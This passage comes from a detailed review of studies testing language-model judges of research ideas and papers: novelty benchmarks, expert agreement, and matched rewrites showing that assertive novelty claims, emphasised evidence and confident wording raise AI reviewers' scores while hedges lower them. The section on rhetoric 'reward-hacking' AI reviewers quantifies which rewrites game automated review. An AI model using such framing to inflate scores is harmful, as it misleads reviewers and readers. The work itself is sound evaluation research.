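The experts gave the same verdict on 60% of the pairs. But two people who both usually favour the authors will often agree by accident. If their verdicts on individual pairs were unrelated, they would agree with probability

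0.78 × 0.56 + 0.14 × 0.38 + 0.08 × 0.06 = 0.49,

where the three terms are the chances that both choose the authors, both choose GPT-5.5 and both call a tie. The same calculation works for every pair of raters.

| Raters | Same verdict | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 and Expert 2 | 60% | 49% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 52% | 47% |
| Gemini and Expert 1 | 22% | 19% |
| Gemini and Expert 2 | 40% | 36% |
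| DeepSeek and Expert 1 | 28% | 24% |
| DeepSeek and Expert 2 | 34% | 32% |

Gemini and Expert 1 agreed on only 22% of pairs, but this is slightly more than chance would give, because Gemini usually chose GPT-5.5's question and Expert 1 usually chose the authors'. The experts' agreement with each other was only 11 points above chance, which could be luck in a sample of 50. So the study gives good evidence that model judges and experts lean in opposite directions overall, but almost no evidence that any human or model could reliably pick out the pairs where GPT-5.5 had the better question.

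*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) reports a more one-sided result. It paired ideas from highly rated conference papers that reviewers had praised for originality with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in a single attempt, given only the name of a research area. A computer science professor read 30 of these pairs blind, including 25 that the strongest judge, Claude Opus 4.6, had got wrong, and chose the human idea in all 30. This is only one expert, but the professor spent about five hours on the verdicts and gave written reasons, and the comparison doesn't have the best-of-five problem.

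### Judges that almost never answer "not novel"

RQ-Bench compares questions with one another. Schopf and Färber built RINoBench, described in *Is this Idea Novel?*, to test whether a judge can also rate an idea's novelty on an absolute scale. It contains 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to the 2022 and 2023 editions of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They kept only papers whose reviewers gave similar novelty ratings, and converted the average rating into a score from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly innovative"). A judge sees a summary of the idea and the abstracts of about 25 related papers, then gives a score and explains it.

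The test set has 277 ideas, of which 15 have a true score of 1 and 34 have a 5. Schopf and Färber measured success with F₁, which they calculated separately for each score. For "not novel", precision *P* is the share of the judge's 1s that are correct, and recall *R* is the share of the 15 truly unoriginal ideas that it found. Then

F₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

expressed here as a percentage. All seven judges, including GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3, got an F₁ of 0.0 on "not novel". None of them correctly identified even one of the 15. Someone rolling a five-sided die would find about three.

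The judges mostly answered 3 or 4. GPT-5 had the best average F₁ over the five scores, at 17.2, but guessing at random would get roughly 18. The judges' average error was about one point. GPT-5 missed by 0.93 points on average, while a judge that answered 3 every time would miss by only 0.86.

*Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) repeated the test with six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Five of the six again identified none of the unoriginal ideas. The same five never correctly gave a 5 either, so Schopf and colleagues describe the fault as a pull towards "medium novelty". That seems more accurate than calling the models generous, because a generous judge would still rate the best ideas correctly.

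In both tests, the judges agreed with the reviewers much more in their written reasons than in their scores. GPT-5's reasons covered about 90% of the points that reviewers had made about what was already known. That figure overstates the agreement, because GPT-5 also made many points that the reviewers hadn't, and making more points raises the chance of covering theirs. Even so, the reasons may be more useful to a user than the score.

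RINoBench's reference scores have a weakness too. ICLR's form asked reviewers to rate "novelty and significance" together, once for the technical contribution and once for the empirical one, and Schopf and Färber averaged the two ratings. The reviewers had read the full papers, including the results. A judge that sees only the idea can't know whether the experiments found anything significant, so some of its errors may come from the test rather than from its judgment.

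Judges do better when the question is easier. Sternlicht and colleagues asked them for a yes-or-no verdict on the novelty of ideas from the extremes of ICLR 2026. The ideas came from papers near the top of their area whose originality no reviewer disputed, and papers near the bottom whose originality no reviewer praised. Claude Opus 4.6 got an average F₁ of 80.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 60.7, while guessing would give about 50. A good judge can therefore separate many of the clear cases and still fail to grade the ideas in between. Verdicts are also fragile. In Sternlicht and colleagues' pairwise comparisons, telling a judge that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not could change its verdict on more than half of the pairs.

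Outside machine learning, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* compared ratings of research ideas by three older language models, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with human ratings on the same rubric. No model's scores correlated above 0.35 with the human ratings on any criterion.

### Votes on whole proposals

*Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected far more expert judgments, on proposals with methods and experimental plans. The study gave 24 systems (14 language models, and five research agents that each ran on two different models) the titles and abstracts of a published paper's references and asked for a new method. Then 105 computer science researchers cast more than 6,000 votes on pairs of proposals without knowing which systems had written them. They compared the proposals on novelty, feasibility, significance, specificity and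 overall quality. Specificity meant concrete technical detail, such as a named loss function (the quantity a model learns to reduce) or evaluation metric. For overall quality, the researchers chose the idea they would rather spend their own time and resources on.

Chen and colleagues turned the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that system *i* beats system *j* depends only on the difference between their strengths:

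P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)).

They then rescaled the strengths to Elo ratings, as used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. GPT-5.1 had the highest rating for overall quality, 1,294, while GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had 830.

Systems with high specificity ratings also had high overall ratings, and Chen and colleagues conclude that experts' judgments of merit are closely tied to concreteness. Some low-ranked proposals were only a paragraph long, and Chen and colleagues describe others as having "conceptual hollowness". One proposed a "dual-pathway system" that would combine a language model with a network for modelling relationships, but never defined how either part worked. GPT-5.1's proposals included equations, baselines and datasets.

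The ratings can't separate specificity from the other criteria. Every pair of criteria correlated above 0.95, so a system that did well on one did well on all. Each researcher also cast all five votes on a pair of proposals together, so a good overall impression of one proposal may have influenced every vote. The votes are consistent with experts rewarding detail, but they would look much the same if better models wrote proposals that were both better and more detailed.

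When two systems were of similar strength, experts preferred the longer proposal 55.8% of the time on overall quality and 58.7% on specificity. Adjusting for length changed the overall ranking noticeably, with a correlation of 0.84 between the original and adjusted rankings. Some of the preference for length is probably justified, because a proposal that specifies its method needs more words than one that doesn't. The judges showed a similar preference, choosing the longer proposal 58.9% of the time on overall quality.

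Chen and colleagues tested 14 judges on the same pairs, counting half a point wherever the experts had called a tie. On overall quality, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the experts 72.6% of the time, GPT-4o 59.5%, and most of the others between 62% and 66%. Guessing would give 50.6%. Agreement was lowest on feasibility, where only three judges exceeded 60%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that judges can't reliably reproduce expert preferences, but experts who voted on the same pair agreed with each other only 56.8% of the time on overall quality. Ties may have been counted differently in that figure and Gemini 3 Pro's, so the two don't show that Gemini 3 Pro predicts an expert better than another expert would. Still, the experts' disagreement suggests that no judge could get much closer to 100%. The arena often paired a full proposal with a paragraph, which made its pairs easier to judge than those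 in Si and colleagues' study, where the best judge barely beat guessing.

All of these votes were on proposals that nobody had carried out. The Stanford execution study found that a detailed plan can impress reviewers and still give disappointing results when someone carries it out.

### Prior work that the judge never sees

A text may leave out the earlier work that determines how novel its idea is. Suppose a grower tested crushed eggshell on tomatoes in 2019 and found less blossom-end rot. One version of the oyster-shell idea cites that trial and explains what oyster shell would add, while another doesn't mention it. A judge that reads only the text might give the first version a 2 for novelty, because it reveals a close precedent, and the second a 4. Both versions propose the same experiment, so the first author would score lower for citing relevant work.

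Li and Chen compared ways of improving research ideas in a small pilot. One method required every change to cite the paper or insight behind it. The judge repeatedly treated those citations as evidence that the ideas weren't original, while it gave credit for novelty to bolder claims that nobody had checked. The pilot covered only three starting ideas, so it shows that this can happen but not how common it is.

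None of the benchmarks above properly tests whether a judge can spot relevant prior work missing from the papers it is given. Sinhahajari and colleagues told their judges to consider only the background papers, so a question that another paper had already answered could still get full marks. In RINoBench, the related work comes from the submission's own citations, and Schopf and Färber removed any idea if the reviewers' reasons rested on papers outside that list. This made the reasons checkable, but it also removed the cases in which a reviewer caught an omission, so a judge could get a perfect score without being able to catch any.

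One remedy is to let the judge search the literature. Li and Chen tried this on their 26 pairs of human ideas and untested rewrites. When the judge searched for each claim of novelty, the human versions' lead on novelty shrank from 19–3 to 13–9. The human versions made precise claims in a crowded field, so the search found similar recent work. Several of the rewrites' claims were too general to match any paper, and the judge accepted them. The shift is not statistically significant, but this explanation comes from the judge's written reasons.

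A vague idea can gain points here because it matches no earlier paper, whereas in HindSight it could lose points for matching no later one. Li and Chen address this by counting a claim as unsupported when the search finds no match for it. Their judge had treated such claims as unrefuted. Search alone may make little difference. When Sternlicht and colleagues gave their judges five related abstracts per idea, the average F₁ changed by between −2 and +5 points on the test that included model-written ideas.

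### A specific method is different from a narrow question

Jiang complained that judges reward grand, vague ideas over specific ones. The experts in RQ-Bench had nearly the opposite complaint. They found many of the model's questions too narrow, like small tweaks to a background paper, yet the judges had scored those questions highly. If judges dislike specific ideas, they should have scored these questions lower.

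The two complaints are about different properties, and a piece of work can have either without the other. Specificity is how exactly a text states what someone will do. Narrowness is how little the findings would matter beyond one paper, dataset or setting.

| | Exact method | Vague method |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad question** | Does soil calcium prevent blossom-end rot in tomatoes, peppers and squash? Grow 200 plants of each with added calcium and 200 without, and count the rotten fruit. | Develop a holistic framework for calcium in agriculture. |
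| **Narrow question** | Would last year's oyster-shell trial have come out differently with the shell ground to 2 mm instead of 3 mm? Repeat it with 200 plants per size. | Explore refinements to last year's oyster-shell trial. |

Jiang argues that judges overrate the top right cell, while the RQ-Bench experts argue that judges overrate the bottom left, and both can be true.

One of the 50 pairs shows what the experts meant. The background paper described AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. The authors asked how to build AlphaZero's kind of search into the training of language models that reason. GPT-5.5 asked what AlphaZero would need to play well under one particular rule of shogi. Both experts found the authors' question less obvious, but both judges chose GPT-5.5's. The judges' choice is defensible under the rubric's wording, since hardly any reader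 of the AlphaZero paper would think of that rule, but few people outside computer shogi would care about the answer.

The judges could recognise narrowness when Sinhahajari and colleagues asked about it directly. On the same 50 pairs, Gemini rated the authors' question as less tied to the background paper 82% of the time, and DeepSeek did so 90% of the time. These ratings agree with Expert 1 on 72% and 76% of the pairs, so Sinhahajari and colleagues argue that they track the experts' verdicts on non-obviousness. But a rule that always picked the authors' question would do better than either judge, agreeing with Expert 1 on 78% of pairs and with Expert 2 on 56%. The pair-by-pair figures therefore don't confirm that the experts disliked narrowness, though the experts' comments suggest they may well have.

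Part of the narrowness came from the original prompt, which told the models to write specific, answerable questions and to stay within the background papers. When Sinhahajari and colleagues removed those demands, Gemini 3.1 Pro's questions became about as broad as the authors', and their score for dependence on the source fell from 1.00 to 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 3. Gemini also judged these broader questions less novel than the narrower ones, with originality falling from 2.39 to 1.90 and non-obviousness from 1.81 to 1.46. However, several instructions changed at once, and the questions lost exact wording as well as narrow scope, so the drop can't be attributed to either one.

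The evidence on method specificity comes from other studies and is weaker than it looks. HindSight suggests that language-model judges overrate vague methods, but Jiang never measured vagueness. Ideation Arena supports the view that experts favour specific methods, but it doesn't show that the judges disfavour them. The best judge predicted the experts' votes on specificity 69% of the time. RQ-Bench can't test this because research questions don't include a method.

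Both complaints might arise because the judge scores how unfamiliar a text looks compared with the literature in its training data or prompt. A holistic framework and an obscure rule of shogi are both absent from the background papers, but that doesn't make the work worth doing. Testing this explanation would require one set of versions of the same idea that differ only in how precisely they describe the method, and another set that differ only in how broad the question is.

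## Rewriting a paper without changing its science

Authors with strong results tend to write confidently, so a confident paper's high score could be due to its results or its confidence. Comparing different papers can't separate the two. Researchers have therefore started to make several versions of one paper, with the same methods and results but different framing, and have a judge score each version. Two 2026 studies did this on a large scale with papers submitted to the ICLR conference, and they give much better evidence about framing than HindSight could.

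### How a matched-pair test works

Suppose someone has finished the oyster-shell trial. Of the 200 tomato plants grown with shell, 12 developed blossom-end rot, compared with 31 of the 200 grown without it. To test whether a judge rewards confidence, a researcher would take five steps:

1. Write two versions of the paper. One has the sentence "Crushed shell clearly reduces blossom-end rot", and the other has "Crushed shell may reduce blossom-end rot".
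2. Check that both versions contain the same methods, numbers and comparisons. If the cautious version had lost the 31 diseased plants, its readers couldn't tell whether the shell worked.
3. Have the judge score each version separately, with the same prompt and without seeing the other version.
4. Subtract the cautious version's score from the confident version's, do the same for many papers, and average the differences. The quality of each paper cancels out because both versions share it.
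5. Have the judge score some unchanged papers several times, to find out how much its scores vary by chance.

Suppose a judge's repeated scores for one text have a standard deviation of σ, which is roughly their typical distance from the average. Chance alone then gives the difference between two scores a standard deviation of √2 σ. For the average difference over *n* papers, it is

√2 σ / √*n*.

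With σ = 0.5, this standard deviation is about 0.7 for one paper and 0.07 for the average over 100 papers. A one-point difference on the tomato paper could easily be chance, but an average difference of 0.3 over 100 papers would be more than four times the standard deviation.

Comparing the two rewritten versions with each other works better than comparing either with the original. A language model usually does the rewriting, and its prose may raise or lower the score regardless of its instructions. Both versions share that effect, so it cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

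### Six ways to reframe a paper

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, applied this method to 120 papers from ICLR 2026. They chose 20 papers from each of six bands of human ratings, from very weak to very strong, and removed the authors' names. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, rewrote each paper in full along six dimensions, once in each direction. With the originals and some combined rewrites, this made 4,200 manuscripts. Five judges scored them: Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

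The judges scored each paper 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, where 5 is just below the threshold for acceptance and 6 is just above it. The table gives the average change from the original paper's score across both rewriters, all five judges and two prompts, one ordinary and one stricter. The stricter prompt lowered the scores but didn't consistently reduce the effect of wording.

| Dimension | Positive version | Change | Negative version | Change |
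|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | Emphasises the reported comparisons and margins | +0.29 | Presents them more cautiously | −0.30 |
| Novelty stance | Claims novelty assertively | +0.19 | Qualifies the claims | −0.35 |
| Scope | Describes the findings as broadly as the evidence allows | +0.14 | Ties them to the settings tested | −0.29 |
| Contribution structure | Lists the contributions early and explicitly | +0.19 | Works them into the narrative | +0.05 |
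| Technical register | More formal | +0.14 | Plainer | +0.03 |
| Vocabulary and syntax | More sophisticated | +0.02 | Simpler | +0.01 |

The two versions' scores differed by 0.59 points for evidence, 0.54 for novelty and about 0.4 for scope. On each of these three dimensions, the positive version scored higher for more than 100 of the 120 papers. The gap was below 0.15 for the other three dimensions, and elaborate vocabulary made practically no difference.

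Half a point matters because many papers sit close to the threshold. The share of reviews with a rating of 6 or more was 13 percentage points higher when a paper emphasised its evidence than when it presented the same evidence cautiously. The gap was 12 points for novelty and 9 for scope. Evidence and novelty framing also moved the judges' scores for soundness and contribution more than their scores for presentation, even though presentation is the score that a change of wording ought to affect.

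Chance doesn't explain the larger effects. Li and colleagues had GPT-5 mini review the same manuscripts three times. Averaging the three reviews instead of using one changed the estimated effects by only 0.04 points on average, and always by less than 0.1.

### Differences between judges

GPT-5.5 rewrote the claims of novelty in assertive and cautious versions, which the judges scored using the ordinary prompt. GPT-5 mini scored the assertive versions 0.29 higher than the originals and the cautious versions 0.38 lower. GPT-5.5's own scores hardly changed, by 0.06 for the assertive versions and zero for the cautious ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored both versions lower than the originals, the assertive ones by 0.15 and the cautious ones by 0.47. Since it scored the assertive versions 0.32 higher than the cautious ones, it seems to have lowered its scores in response to the rewriting itself. Comparing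 only the assertive versions with the originals would wrongly suggest that Sonnet 5 penalises assertiveness.

Li and colleagues also found that papers with low original scores tended to rise after rewriting, while those with high scores tended to fall. Under the ordinary prompt, emphasising the evidence added 1.05 points on average to papers that had started between 1 and 3, and took 0.19 from those that had started between 8 and 10. Much of this is probably due to chance, because the original scores came from a single review per judge and prompt. Many of the papers with a 3 had been unlucky and would have scored higher on a second review without any changes. No such pattern appeared when Li and colleagues grouped the papers by their human ratings instead, as one would expect if chance had produced it.

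### Pushing every dimension at once

An author who wanted a higher score would presumably push all six dimensions in the positive direction, so Li and colleagues tested that too. Opus 4.8's combined rewrites gained 0.38 points on average, and GPT-5.5's gained 0.03. Emphasising the evidence alone gained more, 0.44 for Opus 4.8 and 0.14 for GPT-5.5. The other five changes seem to have added nothing, and may have reduced the gain.

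Applying the combined rewrite again to its own output raised Opus 4.8's gain to 0.52, and a third round added little. Giving the rewriter a review of its draft worked no better than having it rewrite the paper a second time without one.

### Did the science stay the same?

Li and colleagues told the rewriters to preserve the methods, results and comparisons. A program then checked that citations, equations, code and links to figures had survived. It didn't compare the numbers in the text, and it couldn't detect whether a broader claim still fitted the evidence. The study therefore relies on the rewriters having followed their instructions.

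Those instructions also changed more than emphasis. For the positive version of the evidence dimension, the rewriter had to make clearer which method, baseline, metric and dataset each comparison involved. Readers have good reason to prefer a clearer paper, so part of the 0.59 may be deserved.

The results for novelty and scope have a similar complication, because the judges' instructions list limited novelty and narrow scope among the typical reasons for a 5. A judge that marks down a paper for describing its own findings as narrow is partly following its instructions. But the same list includes claims that are stronger than the evidence, so the judges also had a reason to mark down assertive versions that overclaimed.

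### Confident and cautious versions of 504 papers

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied confidence with more papers and more checks on the rewriting. They took 504 papers from ICLR 2026, half accepted and half rejected, and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each one in a confident style and again in a cautious one. The styles differ mainly in their hedges, words such as "may" and "suggests" that weaken an author's commitment to a claim, and their boosters, words such as "clearly" and "demonstrates" that strengthen it.

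Macharla Vasu and colleagues checked the content with several automatic measures. More than 70% of the sentences in each style were identical to sentences in the original. AlignScore, a program that estimates whether two texts agree on the facts, scored the confident versions 0.965 out of 1 and the cautious ones 0.895.

Six judges then rated every version from 1 to 10.

| Judge | Confident version higher | Cautious version higher | Same score | Average for original | Average for confident | Average for cautious |
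|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 39% | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36% | 10% | 55% | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 26% | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

All six judges favoured the confident versions, each by a statistically significant margin. The preference appeared for both accepted and rejected papers, except that Gemini's preference among rejected papers was too small to distinguish from chance.

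Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for about 200 papers and the cautious version higher for about 30. If wording made no difference, those 230 papers should have split roughly in half. The average difference was 0.41 points. To measure noise, Macharla Vasu and colleagues had each judge score ten papers ten times, and Sonnet 4.6's scores had a standard deviation of 0.49. The formula above then gives a typical chance difference of √2 × 0.49 / √504, or about 0.03, so the observed difference is more than ten times as large. Gemini 3.5 Flash's scores were much noisier, with a standard deviation of 1.24. Its average difference was 0.22, less than three times its typical chance difference of 0.08.

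Macharla Vasu and colleagues counted a rating of 5 or more as acceptance. By that rule, Sonnet 4.6 accepted the confident version and rejected the cautious one for 21.0% of the papers (about 106), and did the reverse for 2.8% (about 14). If every author switched from the cautious style to the confident one, Sonnet 4.6's acceptance rate would rise by about 18 percentage points.

Some decisions would flip even without a bias, because a paper near the acceptance threshold can land on either side by chance. The same study also compared two versions of each paper that differed in how native-like their English was. Sonnet 4.6 accepted only one of the two for 16% of papers, and these decisions favored each style about equally often. When the versions differed in confidence instead, it accepted only one for 24% of papers, and nearly all of these decisions favored the same style. Gemma 3 and Qwen3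 VL almost never changed a decision, because they accepted nearly every paper regardless of style.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues also compared three of the judges with human reviewers. Sonnet 4.6's scores were closest to the reviewers', but it also favoured confident wording the most of the three, so agreement with people doesn't guarantee that wording has little effect on a judge.

### Native-like English made little difference

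For the language comparison, Opus 5 wrote two grammatical versions, one with the wider vocabulary and more varied phrasing typical of native speakers, and one with a narrower range. None of the six judges had a statistically significant preference, and the most lopsided result was 1.3 to 1.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues showed that the versions differed enough for a judge to detect. When they told the judges to give substantial weight to writing style, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the native-like version for 44% of papers and the other for 10%. Even without that instruction, four of the six judges gave the native-like versions slightly higher scores for clarity, so they detected the difference, but it hardly affected their overall ratings.

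Confidence mattered more than native-like writing when the two conflicted. In a subset of 126 papers, Sonnet 4.6 preferred confident, non-native-like versions to cautious, native-like ones for 24% of papers, and the reverse for 4%. This is somewhat reassuring for researchers who write in a second language, but the study didn't include papers with real grammatical mistakes, which might fare worse.

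### Do hedges cause the penalty?

The cautious versions contain more hedges and fewer boosters, and either difference could explain their lower scores. Macharla Vasu and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by using a program to add or remove these words in the rewritten papers, then having three judges score the results.

| Edit | GPT-5.5: edited / unedited version higher | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
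|---|---|---|---|
| Add hedges to the confident version | 7% / 23% | 6% / 39% | 26% / 40% |
| Remove boosters from the confident version | 14% / 15% | 14% / 23% | 28% / 31% |
| Add boosters to the cautious version | 7% / 21% | 12% / 23% | 22% / 37% |

Adding hedges lowered every judge's scores, while removing boosters clearly affected only Sonnet 4.6's scores. Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that judges consistently penalise hedging.

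But adding boosters also lowered the scores, which is unexpected if judges reward confidence. The program inserted words by rule, which can produce awkward sentences such as "This clearly may suggest an effect", and the judges may have penalised the awkwardness. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini, the added boosters lowered scores about as much as the added hedges did. Sonnet 4.6 penalised the hedges about three times as heavily as the boosters, but the program had inserted about three times as many hedges.

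Combining these tests with the main comparison gives better evidence that hedges lower scores. In the main comparison, Opus 5 wrote both versions in natural prose, and the cautious ones still scored lower. Removing boosters hardly changed the scores from two of the three judges, so most of the gap probably comes from hedges or other cautious phrasing.

### Caution loses more than assertion gains

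In Li and colleagues' study, qualifying the claims of novelty lowered scores nearly twice as much as asserting them raised scores, and narrowing the scope lowered scores about twice as much as broadening it raised them. The imbalance was larger in the confidence study. Averaged over the six judges, the cautious versions scored 0.50 below the originals, and the confident versions also scored lower, by 0.10. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 rated the confident versions significantly higher than the originals.

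Rewriting may itself have lowered a paper's score in that study. Opus 5 was instructed to delete every reference to an appendix, while the unmodified originals presumably kept theirs. A judge that reads "we give the full proof in the appendix" may credit the paper with a proof the judge can't see.

The cautious versions also moved further from the originals than the confident versions did. The original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6. In a 6,000-word paper, the confident rewrite would remove about four hedges and the cautious rewrite would add more than 70. ICLR authors already hedge so little that they have little to gain by hedging less. The imbalance in scores suggests that an author who is far more cautious than everyone else will get lower scores. Because the two rewrites changed such different numbers of hedges, it doesn't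 show that a judge reacts more strongly to an added hedge than to a removed one.

Evidence framing is the exception, since its gain and loss were almost equal. It also complicates the claim that judges favour vagueness, because emphasising a paper's evidence meant naming the baselines, datasets and margins, which made the paper more specific. The judges rewarded this change more than any other, and about twice as much as broader scope. They seem to reward both large claims and concrete evidence, at least in finished papers.

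Jiang's complaint in HindSight was about ideas, which have no results to emphasise. A judge has less information about an idea than about a finished paper, so it might give more weight to claims of novelty and scope, though neither of these studies tested that.

### Is a hedge part of the science?

Both studies assume that making a paper's claims more or less cautious leaves its science unchanged. That is debatable, because "shell reduces rot" and "shell may reduce rot" don't mean the same thing. A hedge shows readers how far the authors trust their result, and authors often know things that readers don't, such as that the greenhouse heating failed for a week. When nearly every claim is hedged, a judge could reasonably infer that there may be a problem the authors haven't described. That inference would be wrong here because Opus 5 added the hedges, but the judge had no way to detect this.

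The automatic checks give this objection some support. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues removed the hedges and boosters before measuring factual agreement, AlignScore for the cautious versions rose from 0.895 to 0.935. The metric had evidently counted some hedges as factual differences.

Some confident versions may change the meaning as well. In an example Macharla Vasu and colleagues take from their own paper, their method changes "the rewrite should preserve the scientific content" to "the rewrite preserves the scientific content", which turns a requirement into a result. If this also happened in the 504 papers, some of the confident versions make stronger claims than the originals.

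The judges' separate scores for each criterion are harder to defend. All six judges scored the confident versions higher on soundness and on how well the experiments support the claims. Any evidence that supports "shell reduces rot" supports "shell may reduce rot" at least as well, so the cautious versions should have scored at least as high on both. Bias is the more likely explanation for these scores. A lower significance score for the cautious versions would be easier to justify, because a result that may not hold is worth less.

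A fairer test would include papers with strong evidence and papers with weak evidence. A good judge should prefer unhedged claims in the strong papers and hedged claims in the weak ones. Macharla Vasu and colleagues split papers by acceptance, which only approximates a split by strength of evidence, because conferences reject papers for many other reasons.

### Titles, numbers and author names

Smaller studies have tested features that are easier to change. In *TitleTrap* (Du, 2025), GPT-4o and Claude reviewed computer-generated abstracts under three styles of title. For the tomato trial, these might be "ShellShield: Preventing Blossom-End Rot with Oyster Shell", "The effect of oyster shell on blossom-end rot" and "Does oyster shell prevent blossom-end rot?" The models often gave higher ratings when the title had a brand name and a colon, and sometimes gave lower ratings for rigour when it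 was a question.

*Surface or Substance?* (Al-Amodi, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, tested how numbers in abstracts affect the scores given by GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Removing the numbers from 36 abstracts lowered their scores by 1.97 points on a scale from 1 to 100. Adding accurate numbers to 27 other abstracts raised their scores by 1.64 points.

Al-Amodi treats this as a bias because the research behind each abstract stayed the same. But the judge was instructed to rely only on the abstract. When "86.6%" becomes "high", the judge has less information about how well the method worked, so a slightly lower score seems right. An AI system wrote the passages that added numbers, and their style may have raised GPT-4o-mini's scores. The effects are small, and they are evidence against the idea that judges prefer vague text.

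Information about an author can also affect scores. In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) had four older models score abstracts from five fields, with and without information about the first author. This information was either an invented CV, impressive or weak, or the name of a famous researcher. Weak CVs lowered the scores more consistently than impressive CVs or famous names raised them.

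The detailed results for impressive CVs and famous names cover only the lowest-scoring tenth of abstracts, and those for weak CVs cover only the highest-scoring tenth. These scores had the most room to change, but extreme scores also tend to move back towards the middle when anything in a prompt changes, so some of the shifts might have happened with any CV. Sajeva and Merialdo didn't include a neutral CV to check this.

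Al-Amodi also describes a larger study by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, who varied the author names on 330 economics papers. Three of four models rated the same papers higher with the names of prominent men or elite universities than without names.

A simple remedy for this bias is to remove the names before the judge reads the paper, as both large studies did. Al-Amodi points out that the wording can't be removed, because the judge needs it to learn what the researchers did.

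### Why wording might affect the score

Self-preference could explain some of the score changes, since language models wrote all the reworded papers in the two large studies, but it can't explain the gap between two versions by the same rewriter. GPT-5.5 also showed no sign of favouring its own prose as a judge. Under the ordinary prompt, it raised scores by an average of 0.09 for its own positive rewrites and 0.17 for Opus 4.8's.

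Both of Li and colleagues' prompts discourage high ratings for narrow work, which probably contributed to the results for scope. The judges' instructions can't explain the preference for confidence, though. Macharla Vasu and colleagues repeated their test on 126 papers with shorter prompts, including one that didn't describe the criteria or the rating scale. With the full prompt, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the confident version for 36% of papers and the cautious one for 4%, compared with 41% and 6% with the shorter prompt.

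Al-Amodi suggests that models learned these preferences from past papers and reviews. Authors with good results can report precise numbers and make firm claims, and conferences accept their papers more often. A model trained on those papers and reviews could learn to treat precise numbers and firm claims as signs of quality.

This is plausible, but none of these studies looked at training data, and the results for native-like English don't fully fit it. An experiment by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, cited by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, found preliminary evidence that human reviewers rate the same abstract lower when its English is less native-like. A judge that had learned all of reviewers' habits should do the same, but these judges mostly didn't. The human experiment may have used more noticeable differences in language, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

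People may also react to confident wording. Neither of the large studies had human reviewers score the rewritten papers, so the effect could be as large or larger in ordinary peer review.

A person or model judge who can't rerun an experiment has to rely partly on the authors' account of it. An author's confidence is useful information as long as authors with weak results hesitate to sound confident. It becomes less useful when anyone can have a model rewrite a paper in a confident style. In Li and colleagues' study, rewriting a paper along one dimension cost about five dollars.

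## Testing whether a judge recognises empty or flawed work

A judge that gives every paper the same score would pass any rewriting test, because no change of wording could move its scores. Judges therefore also need a test in which the substance gets better or worse.

### Fifteen versions of 600 ideas

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, varied both wording and substance. Their benchmark, SciStyleBench, starts from 600 ideas in NeurIPS and ICLR papers, on subjects from computer science to economics. DeepSeek-V3, an open model, rewrote them, so that each idea has 15 versions:

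- Three are neutral: the original, a paraphrase, and a plain version without rhetoric.
- Five change only the presentation, by adding length, a grand narrative, overconfidence, claims of novelty or claims of practical value.
- Three change the substance. The hollow version drops the supporting content but keeps the persuasive presentation, the flawed version has a weakness in its logic, and the enriched version has extra substantive information.
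- Four are mixtures, such as a hollow idea with a grand narrative and claims of novelty, or a flawed idea in overconfident language.

Judges scored the versions for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity under three conditions: with no background literature, with a fixed set of papers from the idea's field, and with the 50 papers most relevant to the idea. They saw only the papers' titles and abstracts. All versions of an idea came with the same papers, so the literature can't explain why one version scored higher than another.

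### Three measures and a worked example

Suppose a judge gives these invented scores out of 10 to versions of the oyster-shell idea:

| Version | What it contains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 200 plants with shell, 200 without, and a count of the rotten fruit | 6 |
| Paraphrase | The same in other words | 6 |
| Grand narrative | The same, as "a new chapter in food security" | 7 |
| Overconfident | The same, but the shell "will certainly" work | 5 |
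| Enriched | Also assigns plants to the two groups at random | 7 |
| Hollow | "Rigorous trials" of shell, with no plants, comparison or count | 5 |
| Flawed | Plants with shell in a greenhouse, plants without it outdoors | 6 |
| Hollow with grand and novel framing | The hollow version as a historic first | 7 |
| Flawed and overconfident | The flawed version, certain to succeed | 5 |

The style bias index measures how far a change of presentation moves the score. If *J* is the judge's score, the index for a version *p* is the average of

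|(*J*(*p*) − *J*(plain)) − (*J*(paraphrase) − *J*(plain))|.

The plain version's score cancels, which leaves |*J*(*p*) − *J*(paraphrase)|. Here the grand narrative scores one point above the paraphrase and the overconfident version scores one point below it, so the index, where lower is better, is (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

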